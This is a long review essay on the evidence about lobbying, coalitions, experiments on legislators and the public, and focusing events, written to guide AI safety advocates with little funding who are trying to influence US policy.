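Money may matter most before a fight is visible. Derewicz reports in *In the lobbies of congress, money matters* that bills on 47 of the 98 issues never reached the floor of the House or Senate. Nobody actively opposed one proposal to require hearing tests for all newborns, but it had little lobbying support, and Congress never voted on the requirement. Supporters got 22 modest grants to states instead.

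Voting records can miss the influence of money. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but wouldn't press other members to do the same. The lobbyist thought the ally wanted to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies. A record of votes would count that legislator as a supporter. Baumgartner and colleagues' sample also leaves out any idea that no lobbyist was working on. If safety advocates give up on AI licensing because the companies look unbeatable, a study like this one would not record the companies' victory.

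Money also helps to recruit the government allies who seem to matter so much. Mahoney and Baumgartner used the same 98 issues to study what brings officials onto a side. An individual organisation's campaign contributions and lobbying spending made no detectable difference, but an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much sides typically differ) in the whole side's pooled resources was associated with 46% more government allies. White House support was associated with 77% more. Mahoney and Baumgartner think that officials have little time and devote it to causes that look likely to win.

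If officials join the side they expect to win, the 78% figure partly reflects their choice of likely winners rather than their effect on the outcome. Mahoney and Baumgartner did not record who joined first, so some lobbyists may have followed the officials, but they believe, based on their interviews, that groups usually came first. Either way, a small AI safety group has less reason to worry about its own budget than about whether its side as a whole looks strong. Recruiting one well-funded ally might do more to attract a committee chair than doubling the group's own lobbying.

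The data are also old, and the interviews took place before super PACs existed. Four years is also a short time for the advantages of money to accumulate. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same 98 issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. If policy drifted towards the richer side over two decades, the even record of the first four years would look like a temporary break from a longer trend.

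### Studies that find more influence for the rich

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in 2014. They took 1,779 policy questions from surveys between 1981 and 2002 and compared what Americans of different incomes wanted with what the government did. Their main result, quoted in Vote Earth Now's *Study: US is an oligarchy, not a democracy*, was that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five economically elite Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

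These figures concern the opinions of well-off citizens, not lobbying budgets. Governments could follow those opinions without anyone spending money, for example if most legislators came from the same social circles. Critics have also objected that middle-income and rich Americans usually agree, so their influence can be told apart on only a minority of questions. More than half of the changes that the elite strongly favoured still failed, which is consistent with the advantage that existing policy had in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample.

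Gilens and Page also recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*. These positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did. Sunlight, which campaigned for open government, suggested that this is compatible with the even record of the 98 issues because most of the more than 10,000 organisations that pay for lobbying each year get little notice. Only a small top tier can afford dozens of lobbyists, who keep up relationships everywhere and discourage opponents from starting a fight.

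The 100 businesses that lobbied most accounted for 37% to 48% of all business lobbying spending, and by 2012 about nine in ten of them had been on the list the year before. In 2009 a business had to spend $4.93 million a year (in 2012 dollars) to make the list.

Sunlight measured how much these organisations spent and how long they stayed at the top, but not how often they won. Baumgartner and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They counted how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side, and found no relationship between that count and success. On 17 issues, members of the list opposed each other. The list included unions and citizen groups, so it doesn't quite match Sunlight's top tier. Still, these findings suggest that even the strongest lobbies do well mainly when other strong lobbies stay out, which fits Stigler's point about cohesive opponents.

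Business may have a bigger advantage in federal agencies than in Congress. Tran and colleagues review the research on notice and comment. Early studies found little sign that commenting gave business disproportionate influence. Later work with more data, including Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules.

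Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues would have missed much of this because they interviewed legislative lobbyists. They point out that the lawyers and engineers who handle regulations for companies often don't register as lobbyists. A company could therefore have an even record in Congress and a much better one in the agencies, which would fit Culpepper's argument that business does best when few people are watching.

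But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove that the group captured the regulator. Tran and colleagues add that computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain.

### Which coalitions win

In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, the number of organisations on a side was only weakly correlated with its success (about 0.10, not statistically significant). The kind of organisation may matter more. Business and labour unions opposed each other on 11 issues, and business won nine. On another 16 issues, business alone faced citizen groups that had joined with unions or professional associations, and it won nine and lost seven. The average citizen group reported spending about a sixth as much on lobbying as the average corporation,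 so winning seven of 16 was a good result for the poorer side.

A mixed coalition is an alliance of groups that usually differ in interests or politics, such as firms and consumer groups. In 1999 and 2000, environmentalists and car makers formed one to support cutting the sulphur in petrol. A new report found that this would reduce harmful emissions significantly more than other measures, such as redesigning car engines, and oil refiners struggled to argue against the science. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced the permitted sulphur by 90%, and the refiners failed to get the rule softened. An AI safety group might look for a similar partner among insurers or banks that would otherwise have to pay when a developer's model fails.

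Coalitions of companies and citizen groups also lose. Telephone companies paid for the whole campaign to abolish a 3% tax on calls and recruited dozens of citizen groups, including some that represented Mexican Americans, who said they had some of the highest long-distance bills. One member told the researchers that the campaign needed "a human face". The citizen groups sincerely wanted the tax abolished, but it survived.

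In *When Diversity Works*, Junk tested such alliances on a larger scale, with 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Junk measured an issue's salience by the attention it got from lobbyists, rather than the more usual measure of attention from the public and the press. Coalitions that united more kinds of interests got more of what they wanted on salient issues, but less on issues of low salience. When many groups are watching, politicians have more reason to fear a decision without broad support, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences. When few are watching, a coalition still faces the difficulties of working with unlikely partners but gets less in return.

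Maraam Dwidar found a different pattern in US agencies. Her research, summarised in the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), examined comments that several organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with many types of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger and better funded, and when the issue drew little attention.

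The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Junk found that whether diversity helps or hurts a coalition depends on salience. Dwidar's result on salience is about coalitions' influence in general, and coalitions could do better on quiet rules however diverse they are. The studies still conflict somewhat, because few agency rules attract much attention. If diversity hurt on quiet issues everywhere, Dwidar should not have found that it helped across so many rules.

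The difference may come from how people lobby agencies. Signing a joint letter takes less work than running a joint campaign, and the groups that sign have already agreed on what to ask for. An official who has to defend a rule in court may also value a sign that several sectors can accept it. A European minister deciding a minor question needs that reassurance less. Researchers could test these guesses by comparing joint letters with full campaigns on the same issues.

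California's records provide a much larger sample. Legislative staff there list the organisations that write in for or against each bill, and the lists for 1997 to 2018 cover 33,176 bills. A simple formula measures how mixed a bill's supporters are:

diversity = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²),

where each *s* is the share of supporters who belong to one type, such as business, labour or local government. If all the supporters are businesses, diversity is 0. If half are businesses and half are unions, it is 0.5, and with five types in equal numbers it is 0.8.

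Bills passed somewhat more often when they had more supporters and when those supporters were more diverse. Moving from 0 to 1 on the diversity scale was associated with about 20% to 25% higher odds of passage, which would raise a bill's chance from 50% to about 55%. Each additional supporter was associated with 1% to 3% higher odds, so ten more would raise the same bill's chance to between 52% and 57%. Having both more supporters and more diverse ones added less than the two separate effects would suggest.

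Like AI safety advocates, groups that represent racial minorities tend to have little money. They sent 1% to 2% of the letters, yet the bills they supported passed about 66% of the time, similar to the rate for business, and about 59% of the bills they opposed failed. They belonged to larger and more varied coalitions than other groups, but gained less than others from coalitions that were both very large and very varied. This disadvantage disappeared in coalitions whose members had often taken the same side before.

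Two bills to limit police use of force in 2019 and 2020 fit the pattern. The bill backed by 66 organisations of six types failed, while the one backed by more than 200 organisations of eight types passed despite strong opposition from police unions. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, was in both coalitions. In the winning one, it worked with a service workers' union that had taken its side 27 times before, compared with 13 times for its union partner in the losing one.

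These associations don't prove that coalitions cause bills to pass. A bill's merits may both attract varied supporters and help it pass, and groups may build their largest coalitions for the bills that are hardest to pass. Even so, the California results give safety groups a reason to begin working with unions, churches or insurers on small bills, so that they have already worked together when a major one comes up. Junk's results suggest not building a broad alliance for every technical amendment.

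### What happens to evidence given to regulators

Submitting evidence to an agency costs far less than a television campaign. Tran and colleagues found that in comments on AI of equal length, civil society groups included 2.3 times as many citations as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as the companies did. Firms may be leaving the legal and documentary work to their associations, in which case comparing safety groups with individual companies exaggerates the industry's weakness.

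Citations are also a rough measure of what a comment contributes. A developer that reports its own test results may cite nothing and still give an agency information that nobody else has. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups draw on many types of source, but the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported. A group can cite court decisions, government reports and journal articles that all support the conclusion it wanted.

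Some civil society groups, like industry, relied heavily on their own work. Of the 38 commenters that accounted for 55% of organisations' citations to themselves, 13 were civil society groups. Safety groups that mostly cite their own or one another's reports give officials an easy reason to discount them.

Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules that agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that officials want to keep control of the policy while building a record that will stand up in court. A safety group that counts its mentions in a final rule may therefore be counting comments the agency rejected. It would learn more by comparing the proposed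 and final wording of the clauses it tried to change.

The remaining third is still a substantial share, although an agency may have made some of those changes for other reasons. Commenters can probably improve their chances by being specific. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns of near-identical letters have had little measurable influence on final rules.

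In Congress, evidence may reach only one party. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), again according to Tran and colleagues, compared the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of American politics. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. The overlap could be low partly because a paper with a single citation can't appear on both sides, and partly because the parties are interested in different subjects. But 5% is low enough that safety advocates shouldn't assume a strong paper will reach both parties. They may have to take it to Republican and Democratic offices separately, with help from researchers each party already trusts.

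## Experiments on lawmakers, experts and the public

Experiments can separate the effect of lobbying from lobbyists' choices about whom to lobby, because researchers randomly choose which legislators or members of the public receive a particular approach. If enough people take part, any large difference between those who receive it and those who don't is probably due to the approach.

### Donors and access to Congress

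In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, an American liberal campaign group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by requesting meetings with 191 members of the House of Representatives. All were from one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that varied a few words of the group's email. The email told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and the rest that they were "local constituents".

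Of the 64 offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the other 127. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raised the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a hundred experiments. But the offices that knew about the donations were not clearly more likely to offer a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), so the main effect was on the seniority of the person who came.

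The 12.5% is only eight offices and the 2.4% only three, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. But the email was a weak version of what donors usually do, because it did not say that the visitors had given to that particular legislator. Kalla and Broockman think people who hand over large cheques in person are unlikely to get less access than the visitors in the experiment.

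The experiment doesn't show that access changed policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The experiment also doesn't show why offices favoured donors. Staff may have hoped for money or assumed that donors knew more about the issue.

Living in the district matters too. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a review by the head of an education campaign group, describes an earlier test in which 69 congressional staff members filled in a mock diary. They favoured requests from constituents, but gave no significant advantage to people connected with a political action committee. All of CREDO's visitors were constituents, so the two results are compatible. An AI safety group whose supporters live in many districts and include some campaign donors could probably meet more senior people by saying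 so, but this option isn't open to a group whose staff and supporters all live in San Francisco and Washington.

### Briefings from lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments that tested whether lobbyists' expertise changes what legislators do. Between 2016 and 2018, three lobbyists gave factual information about real proposals to randomly chosen members of two state legislatures.

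In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met legislators in their offices and briefed each one on four bills drawn at random from a list of 16. A legislative staffer for the Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. In a Northern state, a private college's lobbyist and the president of an association of colleges sent legislators research on student aid, and the lobbyist also sent research on building grants. The researchers counted how many legislators cosponsored the bills in the Southern state and how many tweeted in support in the Northern state.

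| Year and state | Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, South | veterans' advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (± 4.1) |
| 2016, South | caucus staff member | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (± 6.1) |
| 2016, North | college lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (± 2.7) |
| 2017, North | college lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (± 3.3) |
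| 2018, North | association president | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The last column allows for some bills being more popular than others, and the figures in brackets are 95% margins of error.

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. For the veterans' advocate, the result rules out an increase of more than about three points. The results from the North are weaker evidence because few legislators tweeted. The college lobbyist could have raised the number who did by almost half without the researchers detecting it, and in 2018 no legislators tweeted.

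Camp and colleagues contrast these failures with the staff member's briefings, which seem to have raised support from 16.3% to 26.7%. They conclude that the information could persuade legislators, but that legislators were cautious when it came from a lobbyist. The evidence for this is weaker than the raw figures suggest, because the staff member's briefings happened to disproportionately cover two bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this reduces the increase to four points, which is within the margin of error.

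An earlier experiment in the same legislature supports the idea better. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus and briefing about 75 legislators, again on four randomly chosen bills out of 16. According to Camp and colleagues, the briefings raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points, or 60%.

A safety group might therefore do better to give its analysis to legislative staff than to present it to every member. But a staff member who works for a veterans' caucus isn't neutral on veterans' bills, so legislators may have responded to someone their colleagues employed rather than to an impartial expert. If so, a safety group needs friendly legislators who will assign their own staff to work on AI, which is the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff's theory says lobbyists should concentrate on.

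### Calls from voters

Constituents may persuade legislators more easily than lobbyists do. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents increased support.

Magee describes two of the few experiments that measured how legislators voted. In New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces randomly chose which of 120 state legislators its supporters would email. The emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. In Michigan, an anti-bullying group did the same with phone calls, and each of 148 legislators received 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, and 65 calls worked no better than 22.

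A 12-point effect could decide a close vote. Suppose a safety bill is one vote short in a committee, and each of two undecided members has an independent 40% chance of supporting it. The bill then has a 64% chance of passing the committee (1 − 0.6²). If calls raise each member's chance of support to 52%, the bill's chance rises to 77% (1 − 0.48²). A small organisation could recruit twenty or so callers per district.

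Bullying was a fairly low-profile issue in Michigan, however, and legislators may have had few other signs of what voters thought. On a prominent AI bill, they would also have polls, press coverage and calls the companies had organised.

Getting supporters to act is difficult. In another experiment that Magee reviews, the political scientist Hahrie Han worked with a health reform group that had 3,750 members. Only 3.7% signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 8.9% when the email mentioned their past contact with the group and 11% when it quoted their earlier survey answers. An organisation can quote its members' answers only if it has kept a record of them.

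Money can still buy a better setting for lobbying, and companies can pay for many more dinners with legislative staff than safety groups can. Camp and colleagues report that Grose and three co-authors found in 2022 that lobbying staff over dinner raised their legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points. The same pitch in the capitol building had no such effect.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

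In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy with a nonpartisan AI think tank, emailing about 7,300 state legislative offices, almost every one in the United States. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other stressing ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

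The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office opened a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy, and Schiff and Schiff write that this was true regardless of party.

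These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had responded, 34% more would mean 6.7%. Opening a link also measures attention, not agreement or votes, and legislators who want to block AI regulation have good reason to read about it too. Some of the increase may have come from the linked material, since a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest is more inviting than an organisation's home page.

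Legislators received these emails a year before ChatGPT's release, when many had heard little about AI. Offices responded more in states that had not yet legislated on AI, so the same emails might attract less interest now that the subject is familiar. The stories were about facial recognition and rivalry with China, so the results don't show how legislators would react to a warning that a future system might escape its developers' control.

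Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. In principle, an email could get a legislator to open a link but make them less favourable to the bill. A safety group that tests its messages on legislators should therefore ask about support for a specific measure and not rely on open rates.

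### Whether advocacy costs experts their credibility

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear that people will stop trusting their science. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear with more than 1,200 Americans. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016), participants read a Facebook post by a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The post had six versions, ranging from a report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for specific measures, such as limits on emissions from coal power plants. People rated Wilson about equally credible whatever the post said, except that his rating fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power stations.

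That exception suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy in general. *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, extended the test to flu, marijuana and severe weather, and compared scientists who gave only information with scientists who backed controversial or uncontroversial solutions. Later researchers interpreted the two studies as showing that scientists lose credibility only when they support a very specific or highly controversial policy. If they are right, an AI researcher would risk little credibility by calling for incident reporting, but more by calling for a ban on training larger models.

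A single social media post is a mild form of advocacy, and Kotcher's team did not test opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. The climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a press release about the study, not to take the study as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), a study in the Netherlands, found that advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility. The researchers showed 996 people an article by an invented professor on the benefits of replacing garden paving with plants. In one version the professor gave only the facts, while in the other he also urged readers to remove their paving and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and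 5.3 out of 7 in every condition, and the advocate's small advantage came mostly from seeming more sensitive and caring.

The advocate's version was also more personal, which could explain its advantage. Garden tiles are one of the least controversial topics in climate policy, but there was still a slight sign of polarisation. The more readers worried about climate change, the better the advocate did compared with the neutral professor, and among the least worried readers he did worse than the professor. Readers of the advocate's version were no more likely to feel that they should do something about their own gardens.

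Van Sebille and colleagues also cite a finding by Shahzeen Attari and co-authors that climate scientists lose much of their credibility when people learn that the scientists' own carbon footprints are large. An AI researcher who warns of disaster while building more powerful systems may face the same problem, and resigning might remove it.

Taking sides between political parties damages credibility much more than supporting a policy does. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts adapted from real ones. Participants rated academics with strongly Republican posts 39% less credible than neutral ones, and those with strongly Democratic posts 11% less credible. Moderate Republican posts reduced credibility by 9% and moderate Democratic posts by 7%. The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000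 people.

The averages combine audiences that reacted differently. Democratic respondents trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred scientists who leaned moderately Republican. Among 135 journalists, Republican scientists were 33% less credible than neutral ones, and their articles were 40% less likely to get into a newsletter. The losses for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero. Alabrese and colleagues cite the large number of liberals to explain this result, so most of the journalists who expressed a leaning were probably liberal.

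An expert who wants to be heard by both parties should therefore keep party loyalties out of public posts about AI. But in a further test, Republicans found economists less credible if they shared research that clashed with Republican views, even if they showed no party loyalty. If AI safety comes to look like a Democratic cause, a neutral researcher could lose Republican listeners just by publishing on it. Safety groups would then have more need of conservative experts, whom Republican audiences will tend to trust more.

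### Telling the public what experts think

Advocates often point to agreement among scientists. The largest international test of this approach was about climate change, where more than 97% of the relevant research supports human causation. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, and 72% of them initially underestimated how much scientists agree. Some then read that 97% of climate scientists think human-caused climate change is happening, while others read a control message.

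The consensus message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to above about 68% of it. The message had less effect on what readers themselves thought and wanted.

| What the researchers measured | Effect, in standard deviations | A typical reader moves above this share of the control group |
|---|---|---|
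| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change had too small an effect on their support for public action to distinguish from zero. Adding that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis worked no better. But the message did not backfire among people on the right or people who distrusted climate scientists. They revised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. The participants were not typical of their countries, since 68% had a degree and most lived in cities.

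A consensus campaign on AI is also harder because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) reports an experiment on climate change and genetically modified food in which some people read that experts largely agreed and others that they were more divided. One of the climate messages put agreement at only 63%. People's beliefs shifted with the level of agreement they perceived. Telling the public accurately that AI experts are divided could therefore leave people less worried than before. Advocates would have a stronger case if they first found out whether experts agree on something narrower, such as requiring developers to report dangerous incidents, and then publicised any agreement they found.

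Frightening people can change their opinions but make them less likely to act. Magee reports two experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline with 101,451 people on an environmental group's email list. Adding a paragraph about how climate change would threaten readers' food or health moved their opinions in the direction the group wanted, but the food paragraph cut the number who signed a petition by 15% and the health paragraph cut it by 13%. Levine and Kline think the threat made people protective of their own time and money. A group that chose its AI warnings by their effect in opinion polls might make the public more worried but leave fewer people willing to phone a legislator.

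### Answering misleading claims

Campaigners can try to correct a false claim after people have heard it, or warn them beforehand. Magee describes an experiment on correction that the political scientist Adam Berinsky ran with about 1,600 people in the months after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. According to a false rumour, the law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. Support for the law was 51% among people who read nothing about the rumour and 42% among those who read it. A nonpartisan correction raised support to 46%, one from a prominent Republican raised it to 48%, and one from a prominent Democrat lowered it to 37%.

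The Republican was persuasive because he had no political reason to defend the law. For the same reason, a company's support for a costly rule is more informative than a safety group's. If a false rumour spreads about a safety group's bill, the group should ask a legislator or firm from the other side to correct the rumour. Putting forward its own best-known supporter may do harm.

Warning people about misleading tactics in advance is called inoculation. In 2017, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested it against the tobacco industry's tactic of presenting unqualified people as experts to make a settled question look open. Without a warning, a text that used this tactic against climate science polarised readers, making supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans were warming the planet. The text had no effect on readers who had first seen the tactic explained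 with an old cigarette advertisement as the example.

This method suits claims that are clearly false. It is harder to apply to AI because several of the industry's main arguments are predictions about costs, start-ups and Chinese competitors, and these predictions may turn out to be right. A general warning that companies exaggerate the cost of regulation could lead people to dismiss an accurate estimate. Advocates can be fairer by explaining a specific tactic, such as a company-funded group presenting itself as a movement of ordinary citizens, and answering the economic arguments on their merits.

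### What a short experiment misses

Most of these experiments tested one email, one article or one meeting. Real campaigns go on for years, and the effect of a hundred messages can't be worked out from the effect of one. People may tire of a repeated message, or they may come to see a position as normal because they hear it often. In Camp and colleagues' 2018 experiment, dozens of colleges were already meeting legislators about student aid at an "Advocacy Day". The experiment measured the effect of one more email, which could be zero even if the whole campaign worked.

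Opponents were also mostly absent from these experiments. Nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills, and readers of Dr Wilson's posts saw no reply from a coal company. An AI company that learned of a successful phone campaign could organise calls too. The 12-point gain in Michigan is therefore best read as the effect of calls when only one side makes them.

The most serious gap concerns control of the agenda. The college lobbyist in the North let researchers choose at random whom he would lobby, but he left a handful of party leaders out of the selection because he had to be certain of reaching them. Those leaders have the most say over what gets a vote. The bills were also mostly in their final form by the time of the experiment. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they help to draft a bill, win over a gatekeeper or get a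 clause changed in committee. A count of cosponsors would miss that influence.

Safety groups can run randomised experiments on the parts of their work that involve many legislators. They would learn very little from randomising the lobbying of a single committee chair, because there is no one to compare the chair with. A coalition active in a dozen states could draw lots to decide which undecided members its supporters phone first, then compare how the two groups voted. This would require almost nothing beyond the calls it already planned to make, and the results would come from AI bills with real opponents.

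## Before-and-after studies of crises and new laws

Researchers study whether a disaster helps the outspent side by comparing what lawmakers did before and after it. They can't run a randomized experiment, as they can with phone calls to legislators, because they can't choose which industries have disasters.

### Which disasters change the agenda

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scandal that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland's model predicts that an event will get more attention when it causes more deaths and damage, has a wider scope, gets more press coverage and brings more participants into the debate. Attention also depends on whether those participants attack or defend existing policy.

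The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Congressional witnesses who spoke about earthquakes in general mostly discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they were talking about a particular storm. According to a student's summary of Birkland's research, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, the difference arose because the coalition behind earthquake policy was broader and more cohesive. An earthquake could therefore open one of Kingdon's policy windows for people with a programme to promote, while a hurricane mostly led to requests for money.

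Oil spills and nuclear accidents give people a company to blame. Groups that benefit from existing policy then have to defend it or play the event down, according to a student's summary on MIT OpenCourseWare. Doing so is harder when the damage is easy to see. Birkland concludes that public outrage over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation.

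An AI failure with identifiable victims and one responsible company would resemble an oil spill. If the harm built up slowly, or nobody could trace it to a particular model, advocates would have much less evidence to cite. The rise in attention to AI risk in autumn 2026 was due in large part to warnings and resignations, so Birkland's disasters are only a rough guide to what will follow.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades. An alarming event makes the public notice a problem that specialists already knew about, and at first people are confident it can be solved. Then they learn how much money it would take and what they would have to give up. Some lose heart, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news. Downs expected that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak of attention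 would usually survive this decline. If he is right, advocates should care more about creating a lasting agency than about winning a tough rule that will be enforced only while the public stays angry.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

Mass shootings allow a better statistical test than oil spills because the United States has had dozens of prominent ones across many states. In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared firearm legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with legislation in other states and years. A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state over the next year by 15%, and the effect grew with press coverage. Mass shootings cause only a small share of gun deaths, but they influenced legislation far more than other homicides did.

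The bills that became law were often not the ones gun control groups wanted. Republican-controlled legislatures passed twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures. Supporters of gun rights can see a massacre as a reason to let more people carry guns for protection, and in Republican-controlled legislatures they had enough votes to pass such laws.

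Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that the Republican share of the vote fell by 1.7 percentage points in counties where mass shootings took place. Those counties might have been moving away from the Republicans anyway, so Yousaf also compared successful mass shootings with failed ones and got similar results. A loss of 1.7 points in one county would seldom cost a party its majority in a state legislature, which may be why Republican lawmakers felt able to loosen gun laws.

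Opponents of gun control also organised outside the legislatures, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions opposing the enforcement of gun restrictions, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Poliquin told the magazine that gun control advocates had become better organised, and predicted that they would have specific policies ready each time the issue made the news. But the study's results suggest that having a policy ready isn't enough when the other side controls the legislature.

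Similarly, an AI disaster could help either side. If a foreign group used AI to attack a power grid, safety advocates would call for stricter testing, while companies could argue that American labs needed fewer restrictions to build better defences. A Congress that leaned towards the companies might respond by preempting state laws and setting a weak national standard.

### The drug law of 1938

In 1933 officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked with three outside lawyers on a bill to replace the drug law of 1906. Cavers, one of the lawyers, later described the effort in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Medicine makers, food producers and publishers that depended on advertising objected to the bill. Their industries had businesses in almost every congressional district, while most of the public had never heard of the bill. The opponents expected some law to pass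 eventually, so they focused on narrowing it.

The consumer side was divided. A militant group called Consumers' Research attacked the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, and dismissed the amended text as "emasculated". Liberal groups that might have helped then gave up on the bill. National women's organisations also disliked many of the amendments, but they worked harder in response and were still campaigning five years later.

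In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the new drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers put the death toll at between 73 and just over 90, while a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts it at 105. The FDA recovered nearly all the remaining stock, but it could do so legally only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implies alcohol, and the product contained none.

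The pending bill would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug once it was on sale. Cavers thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened even under that bill, because no version of it required proof of safety before a drug was sold. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a new bill to fill that gap, and Chapman's text went into the larger bill. The other big disputes ended much as they might have without the deaths.

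| Dispute | Before the deaths | In the 1938 legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Selling new drugs | companies did not have to show that a drug was safe | companies must show safety before sale |
| Policing advertisements | the House voted 190 to 70 in 1936 against giving the FDA control even of advertising that affected health | the Federal Trade Commission keeps control, with somewhat stronger powers |
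| Challenging regulations in court | apple growers, worried about limits on insecticide residues, wanted judges to re-examine the scientific facts | growers get a weaker version of what they wanted |
| Seizing a mislabelled product in several places at once | the Senate voted 44 to 29 in 1935 to restrict this power | Congress restricts it, in a form that Cavers considered harmless |

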